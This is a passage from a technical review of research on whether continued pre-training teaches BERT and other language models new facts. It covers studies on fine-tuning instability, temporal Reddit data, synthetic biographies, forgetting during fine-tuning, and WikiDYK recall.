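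One proposed remedy is to add less information. The model receives only the facts that Grumpy Cat, an internet celebrity, is a cat and an animal, rather than everything Wikidata holds about it. On FewRel, a task of identifying the relation between two entities in a sentence, the model scored 87.3 with matching concepts and 83.4 with random ones, while plain BERT scored 84.9. The content clearly matters here, since random concepts lowered the score below plain BERT's. This makes sense, because knowing that one entity is a person and the other a city narrows down how they might be related. In labelling phrases, however, the gap between matching and random concepts was only 0.4 points, which is within the variation between runs.

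All these systems receive the facts along with each text, so they don't need to store or recall them. After continued pre-training, BERT would have to recall the facts from its weights alone. However, Fu and colleagues note that adding database knowledge during pre-training has had some success. Onoe and colleagues also found that the right definition of an entity helped more than a random one, perhaps because a model can use an ordinary sentence more easily than a database entry.

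### One sentence of extra training

Extra training can also change a score by chance. According to *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (2020), fine-tuning BERT on the same data with different random seeds gives widely varying results. One cause is that the gradients, which determine how each weight changes, can shrink almost to nothing early in training, so the model has difficulty learning. The other is that, later in training, runs that fit the training examples equally well can still perform differently on new ones.

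A single failed run can distort an average. If four runs score 65 and a fifth gets stuck at 40, the average is 60. A version of BERT with no failed runs would average 65, and would appear to have gained five points from whatever text it was last trained on.

In "Breaking Bert: One Sentence makes the Difference", a chapter in *Exploring New Technologies in Healthcare*, Bacco (2023) examined how little further training it takes to affect BERT. Bacco fine-tuned the original BERT and further-trained versions on 100, 200 or 500 labelled examples, using 25 variants of each model that differed in details such as the starting weights of the new output layer. Bacco compared models that had the same output layer and the same examples in the same order, so that only the further training could account for a difference.

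Some of that further training used a learning rate of $10^{-10}$. The learning rate scales each change to the weights, and Chiang and Lee used one 500,000 times as large for pre-training. Changes as small as those made at $10^{-10}$ can't plausibly teach BERT a fact, so any effect they have on the score is a sign of instability. Instability is most likely when there are few labelled examples, which is also when people are most likely to turn to continued pre-training.

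### Do the gains from subject text require facts?

Training on relevant text helps, sometimes by a lot. In Gururangan and colleagues' experiments, text from the subject area added about 12 points on identifying the purpose of a citation. BioBERT continued BERT's training on 4.5 billion words of biomedical abstracts and 13.5 billion words of full papers. According to He and colleagues, it surpassed the original BERT on many biomedical tasks, such as recognizing clinical concepts and answering questions. In question answering, the model often receives a passage that contains the answer, so it doesn't necessarily need stored facts.

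Some of the gains don't require facts about entities. In *How to age BERT Well*, Harju and van der Goot (2025) continued training BERT models on Old English and found that this substantially improved part-of-speech tagging, the task of labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on. A multilingual BERT reached 94% accuracy. The task required it to learn Old English grammar and vocabulary, but not facts about the people mentioned in the texts. Identifying the purpose of a citation is probably similar, because a phrase like "we follow the method of" is more useful than any fact about the cited paper.

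Evidence from dialogue systems also suggests that further training can raise scores by teaching skills. *Different Strokes for Different Folks* (2021) describes further training for systems that help users complete tasks, which combines predicting masked words with other exercises. Leaving out masked-word prediction lowered scores on almost all the later tasks, but using it alone was not enough. The researchers recommend adding an exercise that trains an ability similar to the one the later task requires.

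Finding and labelling names is more likely to need facts. To label Westerbork as a camp instead of a village, a model may need to know what happened there, unless the sentence makes it clear. In *HoloBERT*, Nanomi Arachchige, Ha and Mitkov (2025) continued BERT's training on Holocaust testimonies and tested it on this kind of labelling. Overall F1 for the first word of each name barely changed, from 89.7 to 90.3. The score for camps rose from 89.5 to 89.8, while ghettos fell from 90.5 to 85.3 and rivers rose from 62.4 to 71.7. If BERT had gained much historical knowledge, one would expect camps and ghettos to benefit more than rivers. But some of these types are rare, so the larger changes may be due to chance.

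The German study by He and colleagues is more informative because its three models were all trained on the same 13.5 GB of medical text. One continued training from GeistBERT, a general German model. The other two started from random weights, one with GeistBERT's vocabulary and the other with a new medical vocabulary. The table gives F1 scores pooled across all labels, so common labels count for more.

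| Task | GeistBERT | Continued from GeistBERT | From random weights | From random weights, medical vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding medical terms in cancer guidelines | 75.0 | 77.7 | 77.1 | 77.0 |
| Assigning disease codes to summaries of animal studies | 80.7 | 76.0 | 89.2 | 88.3 |
| Assigning medical specialties to case reports | 92.6 | 94.2 | 94.6 | 92.2 |

The study also covers two sets of hospital discharge letters, but GeistBERT's published scores on them are identical to other scores in the same table. This is probably a copying error, so these scores can't show how much the medical text helped. The differences on the case reports don't mean much either, since the test set has only about 53 documents.

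The medical vocabulary helped with the discharge letters. Of the two models that started from random weights, the one with the medical vocabulary scored 84.7 on letters about cancer and 90.4 on letters about heart disease, while the other scored 82.1 and 89.1. Both models had the same facts available, so this advantage probably comes from how the tokenizer splits medical words.

The result for the animal studies is harder to explain. Continued pre-training lowered GeistBERT's score by almost five points, but a model trained from random weights on the same text scored well above GeistBERT. He and colleagues suggest that what the model had learned from general text interfered with the further training. But BioGottBERT, an older medical model that was also trained further from a general German model, scored 88.1 on the same task. Since He and colleagues trained only one model of each kind, the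 low score may be due to chance.

Two other models in the comparison, medBERT.de and GeBERTa, were pre-trained on text that included the cancer guidelines. They scored 74.7 and 76.5 at finding medical terms in those guidelines. Both scored below the model that continued from GeistBERT, whose training text was meant to exclude the guidelines. Training on the test documents gave medBERT.de no visible advantage even over GeistBERT itself, although the two models also differ in design and in the amount of training text.

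## Why knowledge learned in continued pre-training may not reach the task

Continued pre-training could add new facts to BERT's weights without affecting its performance on a later task. The task may not require the facts. BERT may have learned them in a form it can't use for the task, for example by linking a symptom to the words beside it instead of to the disease. Or fine-tuning may overwrite the facts, or teach BERT to rely on something else. Depending on the cause, the remedy could be a different task, different training text or a different way of fine-tuning.

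### When the task doesn't require the facts

Röttger and Pierrehumbert tested whether BERT benefits more from text written at the right time than from similar text written at other times. They continued pre-training BERT-base on Reddit comments from March 2017 to February 2020, producing one version for each of the 36 months. They trained each version for one pass over a million comments from that month, taken from two news forums. They trained a comparison model in the same way on a million comments from the same forums, spread evenly over all 36 months. Both kinds of model should get the usual benefits of training on relevant text, so any difference between them should come from the timing.

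The researchers first hid words in 5,000 political comments from each month and tested how well every model predicted them. The best model for a month was always the one trained on that month's news. On average, its perplexity was 1.03% lower than the comparison model's. Models also did better on comments from before their training month than on later ones. The model trained on December 2018 news was 0.9% worse than the comparison model on comments from December 2017, while the model trained on December 2017 news was 2.6% worse on comments from December 2018. This makes sense if people keep mentioning events for a while after they happen but can't mention them beforehand.

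Proper nouns made up only 4.76% of the hidden tokens but accounted for 37.46% of the improvement. If those shares hold on average, the probability BERT gave the right token in a proper noun rose by roughly 8%, for example from 0.100 to 0.108, though a few names improved far more. The most improved tokens included the end of "Kavanaugh" in October 2018, when Brett Kavanaugh joined the US Supreme Court, and part of "2019-nCoV", an early name for the virus that causes COVID-19, in February 2020. The virus was missing from BERT's original training text, so BERT had learned something about a new entity. But a model can learn that a name is likely to come up without learning any facts about what it refers to.

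The downstream task was to identify which of five political forums a comment came from. The forums ranged from one for supporters of Donald Trump to one for the far left. Guessing would give a macro F1 of about 20. Röttger and Pierrehumbert fine-tuned the models on 2,000 or 20,000 labelled comments, either from all months or only from the test month. The table gives the average macro F1 over the 36 months.

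| Extra training text | 2,000 labels, all months | 20,000 labels, all months | 2,000 labels, test month | 20,000 labels, test month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.95 | 43.21 | 37.59 | 45.41 |
| News from all months | 39.11 | 43.84 | 40.19 | 46.02 |
| News from the test month | 39.01 | 43.81 | 40.38 | 46.12 |

News comments helped, but matching their month to the test month changed the score by at most 0.19 points. Timing mattered more for the labelled comments. Without any extra training text, using 20,000 labels from the test month instead of from all months raised the score from 43.21 to 45.41. So the clues that separate the forums do change over time, but the models didn't learn those changes from the news comments.

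To find out why, the researchers took the 10% of proper-noun tokens whose predictions had improved most, which corresponded to 4,120 word pieces, counted separately for each month. About two thirds of these pieces appeared in more than one forum that month, so the name alone wasn't enough to identify a comment's forum. For example, the last piece of "Kavanaugh" appeared in names in 67 of the 5,000 test comments from October 2018, across all five forums. Pieces that appeared in only one forum would have been better clues, but they appeared in an average of only 1.28 comments each, too few to help much.

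The forums differed more in how people talked about an event than in which events they mentioned. When Trump fired Rex Tillerson, his secretary of state, in March 2018, one user in a mostly liberal forum expressed sympathy for Tillerson, while one in the Trump forum called him a "globalist" as an insult. The two news forums banned overtly partisan posts, so they would have contained few such differences for BERT to learn from.

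This is good evidence that a model can get better at predicting new names without getting better at a task, but weaker evidence about what happens when a model first learns of an entity. The comparison model was also trained on about 28,000 comments from each month, which probably included some mentions of Kavanaugh, though fewer. Röttger and Pierrehumbert expect the timing of the text to matter more when an event is relevant to only one of the labels. For example, information about a local news event could help a model identify which regional news site a comment came from.

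Checking claims about COVID-19 is different because facts about the disease are plainly relevant. It is therefore harder to explain the lack of a content effect by saying that the task didn't require facts, though BERT can still answer without them when the wording reveals the answer.

### When the fact is tied to the wrong words

A model can repeat a sentence perfectly and still be unable to answer a question about it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, showed this with biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gives, in six sentences, the person's date of birth, birth city, university, main subject, employer and employer's city. Anya Briar Forger, for example, was born in Princeton on October 2, 1996, studied communications at MIT and worked at Meta in Menlo Park. The researchers drew every detail at random except the employer's city, which follows from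 the employer, so a model can't work out the details from the person's name.

They trained a causal model like GPT-2, with 124 million weights, from scratch on the biographies alone. They then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested it on the same kinds of questions about the other half. The model had been trained on those people's biographies, but not on any questions about them. Only exact answers counted as correct.

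When each person had one biography, always with the sentences in the same order, the model got 9.7% of the answers right. It had seen the biographies about 540 times and could predict the start of each detail in them more than 99% of the time. A model with 682 million weights, trained for 1,350 passes, did no better. The researchers then varied the text without changing the facts or the total amount of training.

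| Biographies of each person | Correct answers about the other half |
|---|---|
| One, fixed order | 9.7% |
| One, random order | 4.4% |
| Five, reworded, fixed order | 41% |
| Five, same sentences in different orders | 70% |
| Five, reworded and in different orders | 96.6% |

Since the amount of training was the same, the model saw each of the five versions only about a fifth as often as it had seen the single biography. Variety helped more than repetition, and combining the two kinds of variety worked much better than using either alone.

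To see why, Allen-Zhu and Li froze the trained model and tested what a simple classifier could predict from its vectors at different points in a biography. When the model had been trained on one fixed biography per person, the classifier predicted the start of the employer's name only about 2% of the time until just before that name appeared, when its accuracy rose to over 99%. The model had apparently learned something like "the person who was born on this date in Princeton and studied communications at MIT works at Meta". A question that gives only Anya's name leaves out most of those clues. When the model had been trained on five varied biographies per person, the classifier could predict the employer almost perfectly as soon as the model had processed the person's name.

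The date of birth was the only detail the model learned fairly well from a single biography per person, getting it right for about 33% of people. The date always came straight after the name, so the model had no other details to link it to.

Overwriting doesn't seem to explain the failures, because fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small number of additional ones helped only slightly. The model could complete the biographies, so it had stored the facts, but it hadn't linked most of them to the names.

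Two other changes helped without varying the biographies of the people in the test. One was to mix questions about half of the people into the training from the start. This raised accuracy on the other half to 86.6%, even when each person had only one fixed biography. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to studying for an exam with past papers. People don't usually train BERT this way.

The other was to add five varied biographies of each of 100,000 other people, whom the researchers call celebrities. They then fine-tuned the model only on questions about the celebrities. Accuracy on people with one biography in a random order rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although the text about them hadn't changed. The model seems to have learned from the celebrities to link details to names, and then done so for everyone else. But the added text had to be similar. In a related experiment that added books and Wikipedia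 articles instead of celebrities, the model still answered poorly. BERT's original training on many well-documented people might therefore not be enough for it to store facts about a new disease in a usable way.

#### Bellevue and its state

Allen-Zhu and Li tested whether a bidirectional model also has this problem, since it can use the words on both sides of a blank and so depends less on the order of the sentences. They changed their GPT-2 model so that every position could draw on every other, and trained it to fill in hidden words, as BERT does, for nearly twice as many steps as the causal model. For the questions, they added one blank for each token of the answer and required the model to fill all of them correctly.

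After fine-tuning, the model did well on dates of birth and main subjects but badly on birth cities, universities, employers and employers' cities. Varying the biographies did not solve the problem. Mixing the questions into the training helped slightly.

Their explanation is that the model fills each blank from the most closely related word it can see, preferably one beside it. Suppose a biography gives someone's birthplace as Bellevue, WA. If "WA" is hidden, the model can infer it from "Bellevue". If "Bellevue" is hidden, "WA" narrows the 200 cities in the biographies down to a few. The program picks only 15% of words, so when it picks one of the two, the other usually remains visible. The model can make many of its predictions by learning that Bellevue goes with Washington State, so it gains less from learning that either goes with the person. The question then hides both words, leaving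 only the person's name as a clue.

A date of birth is different because its parts are independent. "October" doesn't help the model predict "1996", so the name is the only useful clue to either. Many of the main subjects are single words, such as "Communications", so the model has no other part to guess them from. A university's name is more like a city and its state, since "Massachusetts Institute of" makes "Technology" easy to guess.

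This explanation is plausible but can't be complete. The 200 cities average about four per state, so the person's name should still help the model choose between Bellevue and Washington's other cities. Allen-Zhu and Li could have tested their explanation more directly by leaving the states out of the biographies. Their model also began with random weights and was trained almost entirely on biographies, so it may have learned differently from a BERT that has already learned English. The tests in WikiDYK, which the next section covers, led to the opposite conclusion about bidirectional models.

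The same thing could happen with COVID-19. Many articles might state that the disease causes "loss of smell and taste". When "smell" is hidden, "taste" is a strong clue, and BERT could learn that the two words go together without linking either to COVID-19. It would then predict the hidden word correctly but be no better at classifying claims about the disease as true or false.

#### The same fact in another form

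Results from standard encoders also suggest that the form of the text matters. In *Knowledgeable Salient Span Mask for Enhancing Language Models as Knowledge Base*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2022) continued masked-word training of RoBERTa-large on about 5,500 passages about people. They then tested it, without any fine-tuning, on facts from the passages, such as where someone was born. Accuracy rose from 24.6% before the extra training to 58.4% after it when the question was a sentence with a blank, but from 2.6% to only 28.1% when it was a list, such as "Shlomo Shriki, place of birth, ___". The list format scored lower even though they had added a list of this kind to 20% of the training sentences to prepare the model for it.

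The gap between 58.4% and 28.1% probably comes more from the odd format than from how the model stored the new facts. RoBERTa was already 22 points worse at lists before the extra training, and the training added 34 points for sentences and 26 for lists. Still, an experimenter who used only lists would have concluded that the model learned much less.

*BERTnesia* (Wallat, Singh and Anand, 2021) found a larger difference when training BERT-base on the facts in LAMA, the collection of fill-in-the-blank questions. One version was trained on the short sentences later used to test it, such as "Albert Einstein was born in Ulm". Another was trained on the longer natural passages that the facts came from. After ten passes through the training data, the version trained on short sentences ranked the right word first for 87% of the Wikidata facts, compared with 36% for the version trained on passages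 and 29% for the original BERT. For a separate set of facts about people's births and deaths, the figures were 96%, 17% and 10%.

These two sets came first in each pass over the training text. The kind of text made almost no difference for the two sets that came last. BERT may therefore have learned the earlier facts from the natural passages and then forgotten them while training on the later ones. Both versions also became far worse at predicting words in ordinary Wikipedia text, so this training was much harsher than normal continued pre-training.

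How far this explains the COVID-19 experiment depends on which fact BERT has to learn. Among 10,000 research texts about one disease, many would say, in different words, that it spreads through the air, which is more like having several varied biographies of a person than one. A finding that appears in a single abstract is more like a fact about a person with one biography, and BERT went through that abstract only once. Rewording such texts several times might help, but Gevers and Daelemans did not test this, because they used their paraphrases in place of the original texts.

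### When fine-tuning overwrites the fact

Fine-tuning changes the same weights that hold what BERT learned earlier. To see how this affects the facts BERT learned, Wallat and colleagues tested BERT-base on LAMA before and after several kinds of further training. They counted a fact as lost if the original BERT could supply the right word from at least one of its 12 layers but the new model could not from any, and as gained if the reverse was true.

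A fine-tuned model no longer has a suitable output layer for filling in blanks, and BERT's usual output layer is designed for the top layer. The researchers therefore trained a new output layer on Wikipedia text for each of the 12 layers, keeping the rest of the model frozen. The table gives the results for LAMA's Wikidata facts, as percentages of the facts that the original BERT could supply.

| Further training | Facts lost | Facts gained |
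|---|---|---|
| Finding answers in a passage | 63% | 11% |
| Finding answers, with some unanswerable questions | 56% | 13% |
| Judging how relevant a passage is to a search | 33% | 14% |
| Filling in hidden words, question-answering passages | 21% | 19% |
| Filling in hidden words, search passages | 43% | 29% |

Fine-tuning BERT to find answers in a passage damaged its stored factual knowledge the most. In the basic version of this task, the passage always contains the answer, so BERT doesn't need to remember facts and the training does nothing to preserve them. Wallat and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning BERT to judge relevance preserves more knowledge because the model has to recognize related things, such as lawnmowers and types of grass in a search about mowing. This is only a guess, but if it is right, tasks that don't use stored facts may also be the most likely to erase them.

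The last two rows show that even ordinary continued pre-training can make BERT lose facts. Training on 8.8 million search passages added more facts than training on the much smaller question-answering set, but also removed about twice as many. The researchers suspect that BERT has limited room for facts and drops some to make way for others. Many of the gains and losses may reflect only small changes, however, because BERT often ranks the right answer second or third, and a slight shift in its weights can then move a fact from one column to the other.

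*BERTnesia* (Wallat, Singh and Anand, 2020), an earlier version of the study, reports how much knowledge remains in the top layer, which is usually the only layer whose vectors go to a downstream task's output layer. On the Wikidata facts, the original BERT ranked the right word first 29% of the time in its top layer and 34% of the time in at least one layer. These figures fell to 6% and 15% after fine-tuning on finding answers, and to 23% and 29% after fine-tuning on relevance. Some of the facts lost from the top layer were therefore still present in lower layers.

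A fact can be lost in BERT's upper layers even without fine-tuning. For "Rocky Balboa was born in ___", the tenth layer of the original BERT predicts the right answer, Philadelphia, but the top layer ranks it 26th. The fine-tuned models had about as many facts as the original BERT up to the sixth layer, and lost facts only in the layers above. This fits the finding by Merchant and colleagues that fine-tuning mainly changes the top layers.

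The two versions of the study agree well on the models that learned to find answers or judge relevance, but not on the models with further masked-word training. The 2021 losses and gains imply that these models could still supply about 33% and 29% of the Wikidata facts from some layer, but the 2020 version gives 23% and 21%. Continued pre-training might therefore have destroyed few facts on balance, going by the 2021 version, or about a third of them, going by the 2020 version.

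These scores can fall without a fact being lost, because fine-tuning can also make BERT's vectors less suitable for predicting words of any kind. For the model trained to find answers, the masked-word loss on Wikipedia text rose from 2.12 to 2.93, even with the new output layer. That may explain part of the drop, but it can't explain all of it, because BERT still lost a fifth of its Wikidata facts after masked-word training on the question-answering passages, which lowered its loss to 1.76.

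Fine-tuning could also leave a fact in place but train BERT not to use it. Verkijk and Vossen reported in 2026 that fine-tuned models may stop relying on meanings they learned in pre-training. This could happen with Check-COVID, where claims containing words like "not" are more likely to be false. If BERT can fit many of the labelled claims from such words, fine-tuning may do less to strengthen its use of facts about the disease. BERT might then be able to recall how COVID-19 spreads without using that fact to label claims.

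Fine-tuning does not always have this effect. The BERT-based system that Arodi and colleagues tested still used its knowledge of real jobs after fine-tuning on thousands of examples. The passages in those examples did not explain the jobs, so this knowledge helped the system answer correctly.

Overwriting is probably also a smaller problem in the COVID-19 experiment than in the question-answering one. Gevers and Daelemans fine-tuned BERT on about 800 claims for at most five passes, so it processed no more than about 4,000 examples. The question-answering model was trained for two passes on more than 100,000 questions, so it processed at least 50 times as many examples. However, Wallat and colleagues tracked facts from BERT's original training, which went over its text about 40 times. A fact from a single pass of continued pre-training may be much easier to erase, and Wallat and colleagues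 didn't track any such fact through fine-tuning.

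## How much and what kind of training makes new facts recallable

In the COVID-19 experiment, BERT went through each text once. Researchers who succeeded in teaching models new facts usually repeated each fact tens or hundreds of times, in varied forms. Even then, models do much better on questions that resemble the training text than on questions that require drawing conclusions from it.

### What one exposure does

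In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) measured how a model changes each time it processes a new fact. They resumed the normal training of partly trained versions of OLMo, a causal model with 7 billion weights, and inserted 120 invented descriptions into the training text. One described the fortieth government of Mars, led by Zorgon and Calidus. The model processed 40 of the descriptions once, another 40 ten times in identical form, and the remaining 40 ten times in different paraphrases. The repetitions were 100 updates apart, where an update is one adjustment of the weights based on a batch of texts.

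They then tracked the probability the model gave to the right ending for three kinds of sentence: sentences copied from a description, rewordings of those sentences, and sentences that required combining several statements. All three probabilities jumped after each exposure and then faded. The jump was largest for copied sentences and smallest for those that required combining statements. Repeating the same description word for word produced bigger jumps than paraphrasing it, even on reworded sentences, but the model also forgot faster, so both methods ended at about the same level. After training on paraphrases, the model improved almost as much on reworded sentences as on copied ones.

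To describe forgetting, Chang and colleagues calculated the share of the gain that was left $t$ updates after its peak:

$$R(t) = \frac{\ell(t) - \ell_{\text{before}}}{\ell_{\text{peak}} - \ell_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $\ell$ is the log probability of the right ending. $R$ is 1 at the peak and 0 when the gain has disappeared. It falls by a roughly constant amount $a$ each time $t$ grows tenfold:

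$$R(t_2) \approx R(t_1) - a \log_{10}(t_2/t_1)$$

Midway through OLMo's pre-training, $a$ for copied sentences was 0.25 after identical repetition and 0.21 after paraphrases. So between the 100th and the 1,000th update after the peak, the model lost another fifth to a quarter of what it had gained.

If a fact comes up too rarely, the gain from one exposure may fade completely before the next, so gains never build up. Chang and colleagues suggest that this is why models learn rare facts badly. They extrapolate that a gain would disappear after roughly 100 billion tokens of other text with OLMo's usual batches of 2,048 passages, but after only about 3 billion with batches of 128. Both figures are rough because they followed the forgetting for just 1,500 updates. The faster fading with smaller batches still matters for BERT, because people often continue its training with much smaller batches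 than these.

The model with 7 billion weights also gained more from each exposure than the one with 1 billion, while additional pre-training made no clear difference. BERT-base is much smaller than both, so it may gain even less. These gains were measured as changes in probability, which show that the model stored something, but Chang and colleagues did not check whether it would give the right answers when asked.

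### Many new entities at once

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, tracked a small causal model from its first update until it could recall facts. They used invented biographies of 64,000 people, like those of Allen-Zhu and Li. By default, training ran for 16,000 updates of 128 biographies each, or about 32 biographies per person. The biographies gave the details in random order, with 20 possible wordings for each detail. The researchers kept five other wordings for the test.

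The model learned in three phases. It quickly picked up general patterns, such as which cities are possible birthplaces. Its predictions then stopped improving for a long time before it began to learn which city belonged to which person. The length of this middle phase grew almost in proportion to the number of people. With more people, each one comes up less often, and the model needs several biographies of the same person to learn that the details stay the same.

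During the plateau, the model was learning attention patterns that connect each detail with the person's name. When Zucchet and colleagues gave a new model the attention patterns of a trained one, the plateau disappeared. When they trained a model on one group of people after another, later groups were generally easier to learn. BERT has already learned useful attention patterns from 3.3 billion words, so it might need fewer than 32 texts about a new entity.

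The plateau was also shorter when some people appeared more often than others, which partly explains why including celebrities helped in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments. Too much imbalance was harmful, probably because the model memorized the few people who appeared often and was trained too little on everyone else.

When Zucchet and colleagues trained a finished model only on new people, its performance on the original people collapsed within a few hundred updates, before it had learned much about the new ones. More new people made this worse. Mixing in biographies of the original people helped the model recover but didn't prevent the initial drop. The attention patterns hardly changed, and a small feed-forward network on its own showed the same behaviour, so the damage was probably in the feed-forward layers. Extra training on people the model already partly knew caused no collapse, and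 raised accuracy on 120,000 rarely mentioned people from around 50% to nearly 70%.

COVID-19 is a single new disease, so learning about it should cause less forgetting in BERT than learning about thousands of new people caused in this model. Chang and colleagues also saw milder forgetting, which Zucchet and colleagues attribute to a smaller change in the training text.

### A thousand repetitions of facts from Wikipedia

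Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Bidirectional LMs are Better Knowledge Memorizers?*, tested recall of real facts. Their benchmark, WikiDYK, uses the "Did you know" section of Wikipedia, where editors post surprising facts from new or recently expanded articles. It has 12,290 facts from January 2022 to April 2025 and 77,180 questions about them. One of the facts is that Kanye West first wrote the chorus of "Gold Digger" from a woman's point of view. The facts were newly featured on Wikipedia, but the entities can be much older, as in this example.

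There are five types of question:

- A direct question asks which song it was, using most of the words of the fact.
- A reworded question asks the same thing in different language.
- A question about another detail asks whose point of view West used.
- A combined question describes West without naming him, as an American artist born in 1977 who reshaped hip-hop, and then asks for the song.
- A question about older knowledge asks who this artist is, to check whether the model has forgotten what it knew before.

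Zhang and colleagues continued training several models on these facts, repeating each fact 1,000 times. Some causal models learned to predict the next word of the same repeated sentence. The bidirectional models filled in blanks of one to five tokens, placed in as many different positions as possible. The researchers also gave causal models the same blank-filling task. They did not fine-tune the models on questions afterwards.

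The table compares Flan-T5 (770 million weights) with Llama-3.1 (8 billion). Each score is the percentage of answers that contain the right words, so "AI expert Tess Posner" counts as correct when the expected answer is "Tess Posner".

| Question | Flan-T5 before | Flan-T5 after blanks | Llama before | Llama after next-word training | Llama after blanks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.2 | 46.1 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 16.1 |
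| Reworded | 0.2 | 33.3 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 12.2 |
| Another detail | 3.4 | 25.6 | 7.7 | 9.2 | 16.7 |
| Combined | 0.3 | 3.9 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Older knowledge | 10.5 | 15.5 | 58.5 | 45.3 | 42.0 |

Repeating the same sentence a thousand times in training did not improve Llama's answers to direct questions. Allen-Zhu and Li found something similar when they trained a model on only one biography per person. Training models to fill in varied blanks worked far better, and it worked best for Flan-T5 despite its small size. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the bidirectional design probably accounts for much of Flan-T5's lead.

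The comparison between Flan-T5 and Llama is imperfect because training changed all of Flan-T5's weights but only a small set of added weights in Llama, and because the two models had different learning rates. Gemma-3, a causal model with 1 billion weights, is a fairer comparison because all of its weights changed during training. The next table gives the scores on direct questions about the same 100 facts, after blank-filling training on those facts alone or together with others.

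| Facts in training | Gemma-3 (1 billion) | Flan-T5 (220 million) | Flan-T5 (770 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 75 | 56 | 78 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 54 | 73 |
| 3,500 | 25 | 45 | 66 |

With 100 facts, Gemma was almost as good as the larger Flan-T5 and much better than the smaller one, but it fell behind as the number of facts grew. Reading in both directions can't fully explain Flan-T5's advantage, because the original T5-large also reads in both directions and scored only 32 with 1,000 facts, compared with Gemma's 50. Flan-T5 has also had extra training in following instructions, which may make it better at answering questions.

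Repeating 1,000 facts more than 1,000 times raised scores on reworded questions by up to 15 points, but the gains mostly stopped after about 6,000 repetitions. Beyond 3,000 repetitions, the models lost up to 10 points on older knowledge. The number of facts per model also limited recall. On the full set, the small Flan-T5 answered only 10.1% of direct questions. This rose to 39.2% when Zhang and colleagues divided the facts by subject among ten copies of the model and trained a classifier to choose which copy should answer.

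### What this means for BERT

RoBERTa-large is the closest model to BERT in the study because neither has a decoder, the part Flan-T5 uses to write its answer one token at a time. After training on 1,000 facts, RoBERTa-large answered 3% of direct questions and none of the combined ones.

RoBERTa probably learned more than 3% of the facts, the share of direct questions it answered fully correctly, because the test made longer answers hard to produce. Zhang and colleagues put ten blanks after each question and had the model fill them all at once. To answer "Gold Digger", it had to predict "Digger" without using its choice of "Gold" for the previous blank. It had also been trained only on blanks of up to five tokens. Its scores suggest that it often got part of an answer right. On direct questions, its token F1, which gives credit for individual words, was 15.6, about five times its 3% score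 for fully correct answers. For T5-large, the two figures were close, at 34.9 and 32. RoBERTa also did better (14%) on questions about another detail, where the answer is often a single word such as "female". However, 100 questions are too few for a precise estimate of how much it learned.

Allen-Zhu and Li found that a BERT-like model trained on biographies also recalled most multi-word facts poorly, which seems to contradict the title of Zhang and colleagues' paper. The two results are compatible, because the tasks differ in several ways:

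- In the biographies, training hid scattered tokens, so the model could usually guess "Bellevue" from "WA" beside it. The WikiDYK training could hide a whole name, which forces the model to use the rest of the sentence.
- The BERT-like model had to fill all the blanks in an answer correctly, as RoBERTa did. Flan-T5 could use each word it had written to choose the next.
- A question about a biography contains only the person's name and the type of detail. A direct question in WikiDYK repeats most of the fact, so the model can answer even if it has linked "Gold Digger" to "chorus" and "point of view" and hardly at all to West.

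Reading in both directions may well help a model learn a fact from a sentence, while filling separate blanks makes the fact hard to retrieve. A BERT model that judges claims doesn't have to write an answer, so RoBERTa's 3% doesn't measure how well it would do. But the masked-word training in the COVID-19 experiment was closer to the biography experiment's than to WikiDYK's, because ordinary BERT training hides scattered tokens.

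### Drawing conclusions from a description

Recalling a sentence is easier than working out what follows from it. In *Can LMs Learn New Entities from Descriptions?*, Onoe, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained models on a one-sentence definition of a new entity and tested them on other sentences about it. They compared this with putting the definition in front of the test sentence without changing the weights.

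They used two main tests. For the easier one, they wrote 170 sentences about television shows, natural disasters and invented people, with a list of possible answers for each. A model that has learned that *Dracula* is a horror series should complete "*Dracula* makes me feel ___" with "scared". The harder test uses 1,000 of the Wikipedia sentences in Entity Cloze by Date, all about entities from 2020 and 2021. The entity's definition contains the missing words for only 29 of these sentences. The researchers also made a set of 152 Wikipedia sentences for which the definition always contains the missing words.

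The first two rows below give accuracy, where higher is better. The others give perplexity, where lower is better.

| Test and model | No definition | Trained on definition | Definition in input | Another entity's definition in input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple conclusions, GPT-Neo | 34.1 | 57.7 | 60.0 | 27.7 |
| Simple conclusions, T5 | 42.9 | 64.7 | 73.5 | 42.4 |
| Wikipedia sentences, GPT-Neo | 38.8 | 36.8 | 22.5 | 55.1 |
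| Wikipedia sentences, T5 | 17.0 | 17.0 | 12.4 | 15.8 |
| Missing words in definition, GPT-Neo | 21.1 | 12.1 | 3.2 | 35.7 |
| Missing words in definition, T5 | 14.3 | 14.3 | 13.6 | 13.6 |

When GPT-Neo had to draw simple conclusions from a definition, training on the definition worked nearly as well as including it in the input. On ordinary Wikipedia sentences, training lowered perplexity by 2.0, compared with 16.3 for including the definition. GPT-Neo gained much more from training when the definition contained the missing words, so it had mostly learned to reproduce the definition.

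Some of the gain on simple conclusions may come from GPT-Neo learning to prefer certain answers regardless of the name in the sentence, such as that every series is frightening. After the same training, its accuracy on sentences about other, similar entities fell from 34.1% to 18.3%.

For the Wikipedia sentences, Onoe and colleagues started again from the original model for each entity and trained on its definition only five times, with a low learning rate. T5 had to predict just one to five tokens of the definition each time, so it isn't surprising that T5 didn't change. But so little training doesn't fully explain GPT-Neo's result. With a learning rate ten times as high, more passes over the definition raised its perplexity on the Wikipedia sentences. Training on the test sentences themselves lowered it, which shows that such updates were large enough to change the model's predictions.

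WikiDYK, with its 1,000 repetitions, has a similar gap. After training, Flan-T5 answered 46.1% of direct questions but only 3.9% of combined ones. Zhang and colleagues also gave models that had not been trained on the facts the three Wikipedia articles that a search program ranked most relevant. With these articles, Qwen-2.5 (7 billion weights) answered 25.8% of direct questions and 25.9% of combined ones. Training worked better for recalling a fact in nearly its original words, but the articles worked better when the model had to connect the fact with something else.

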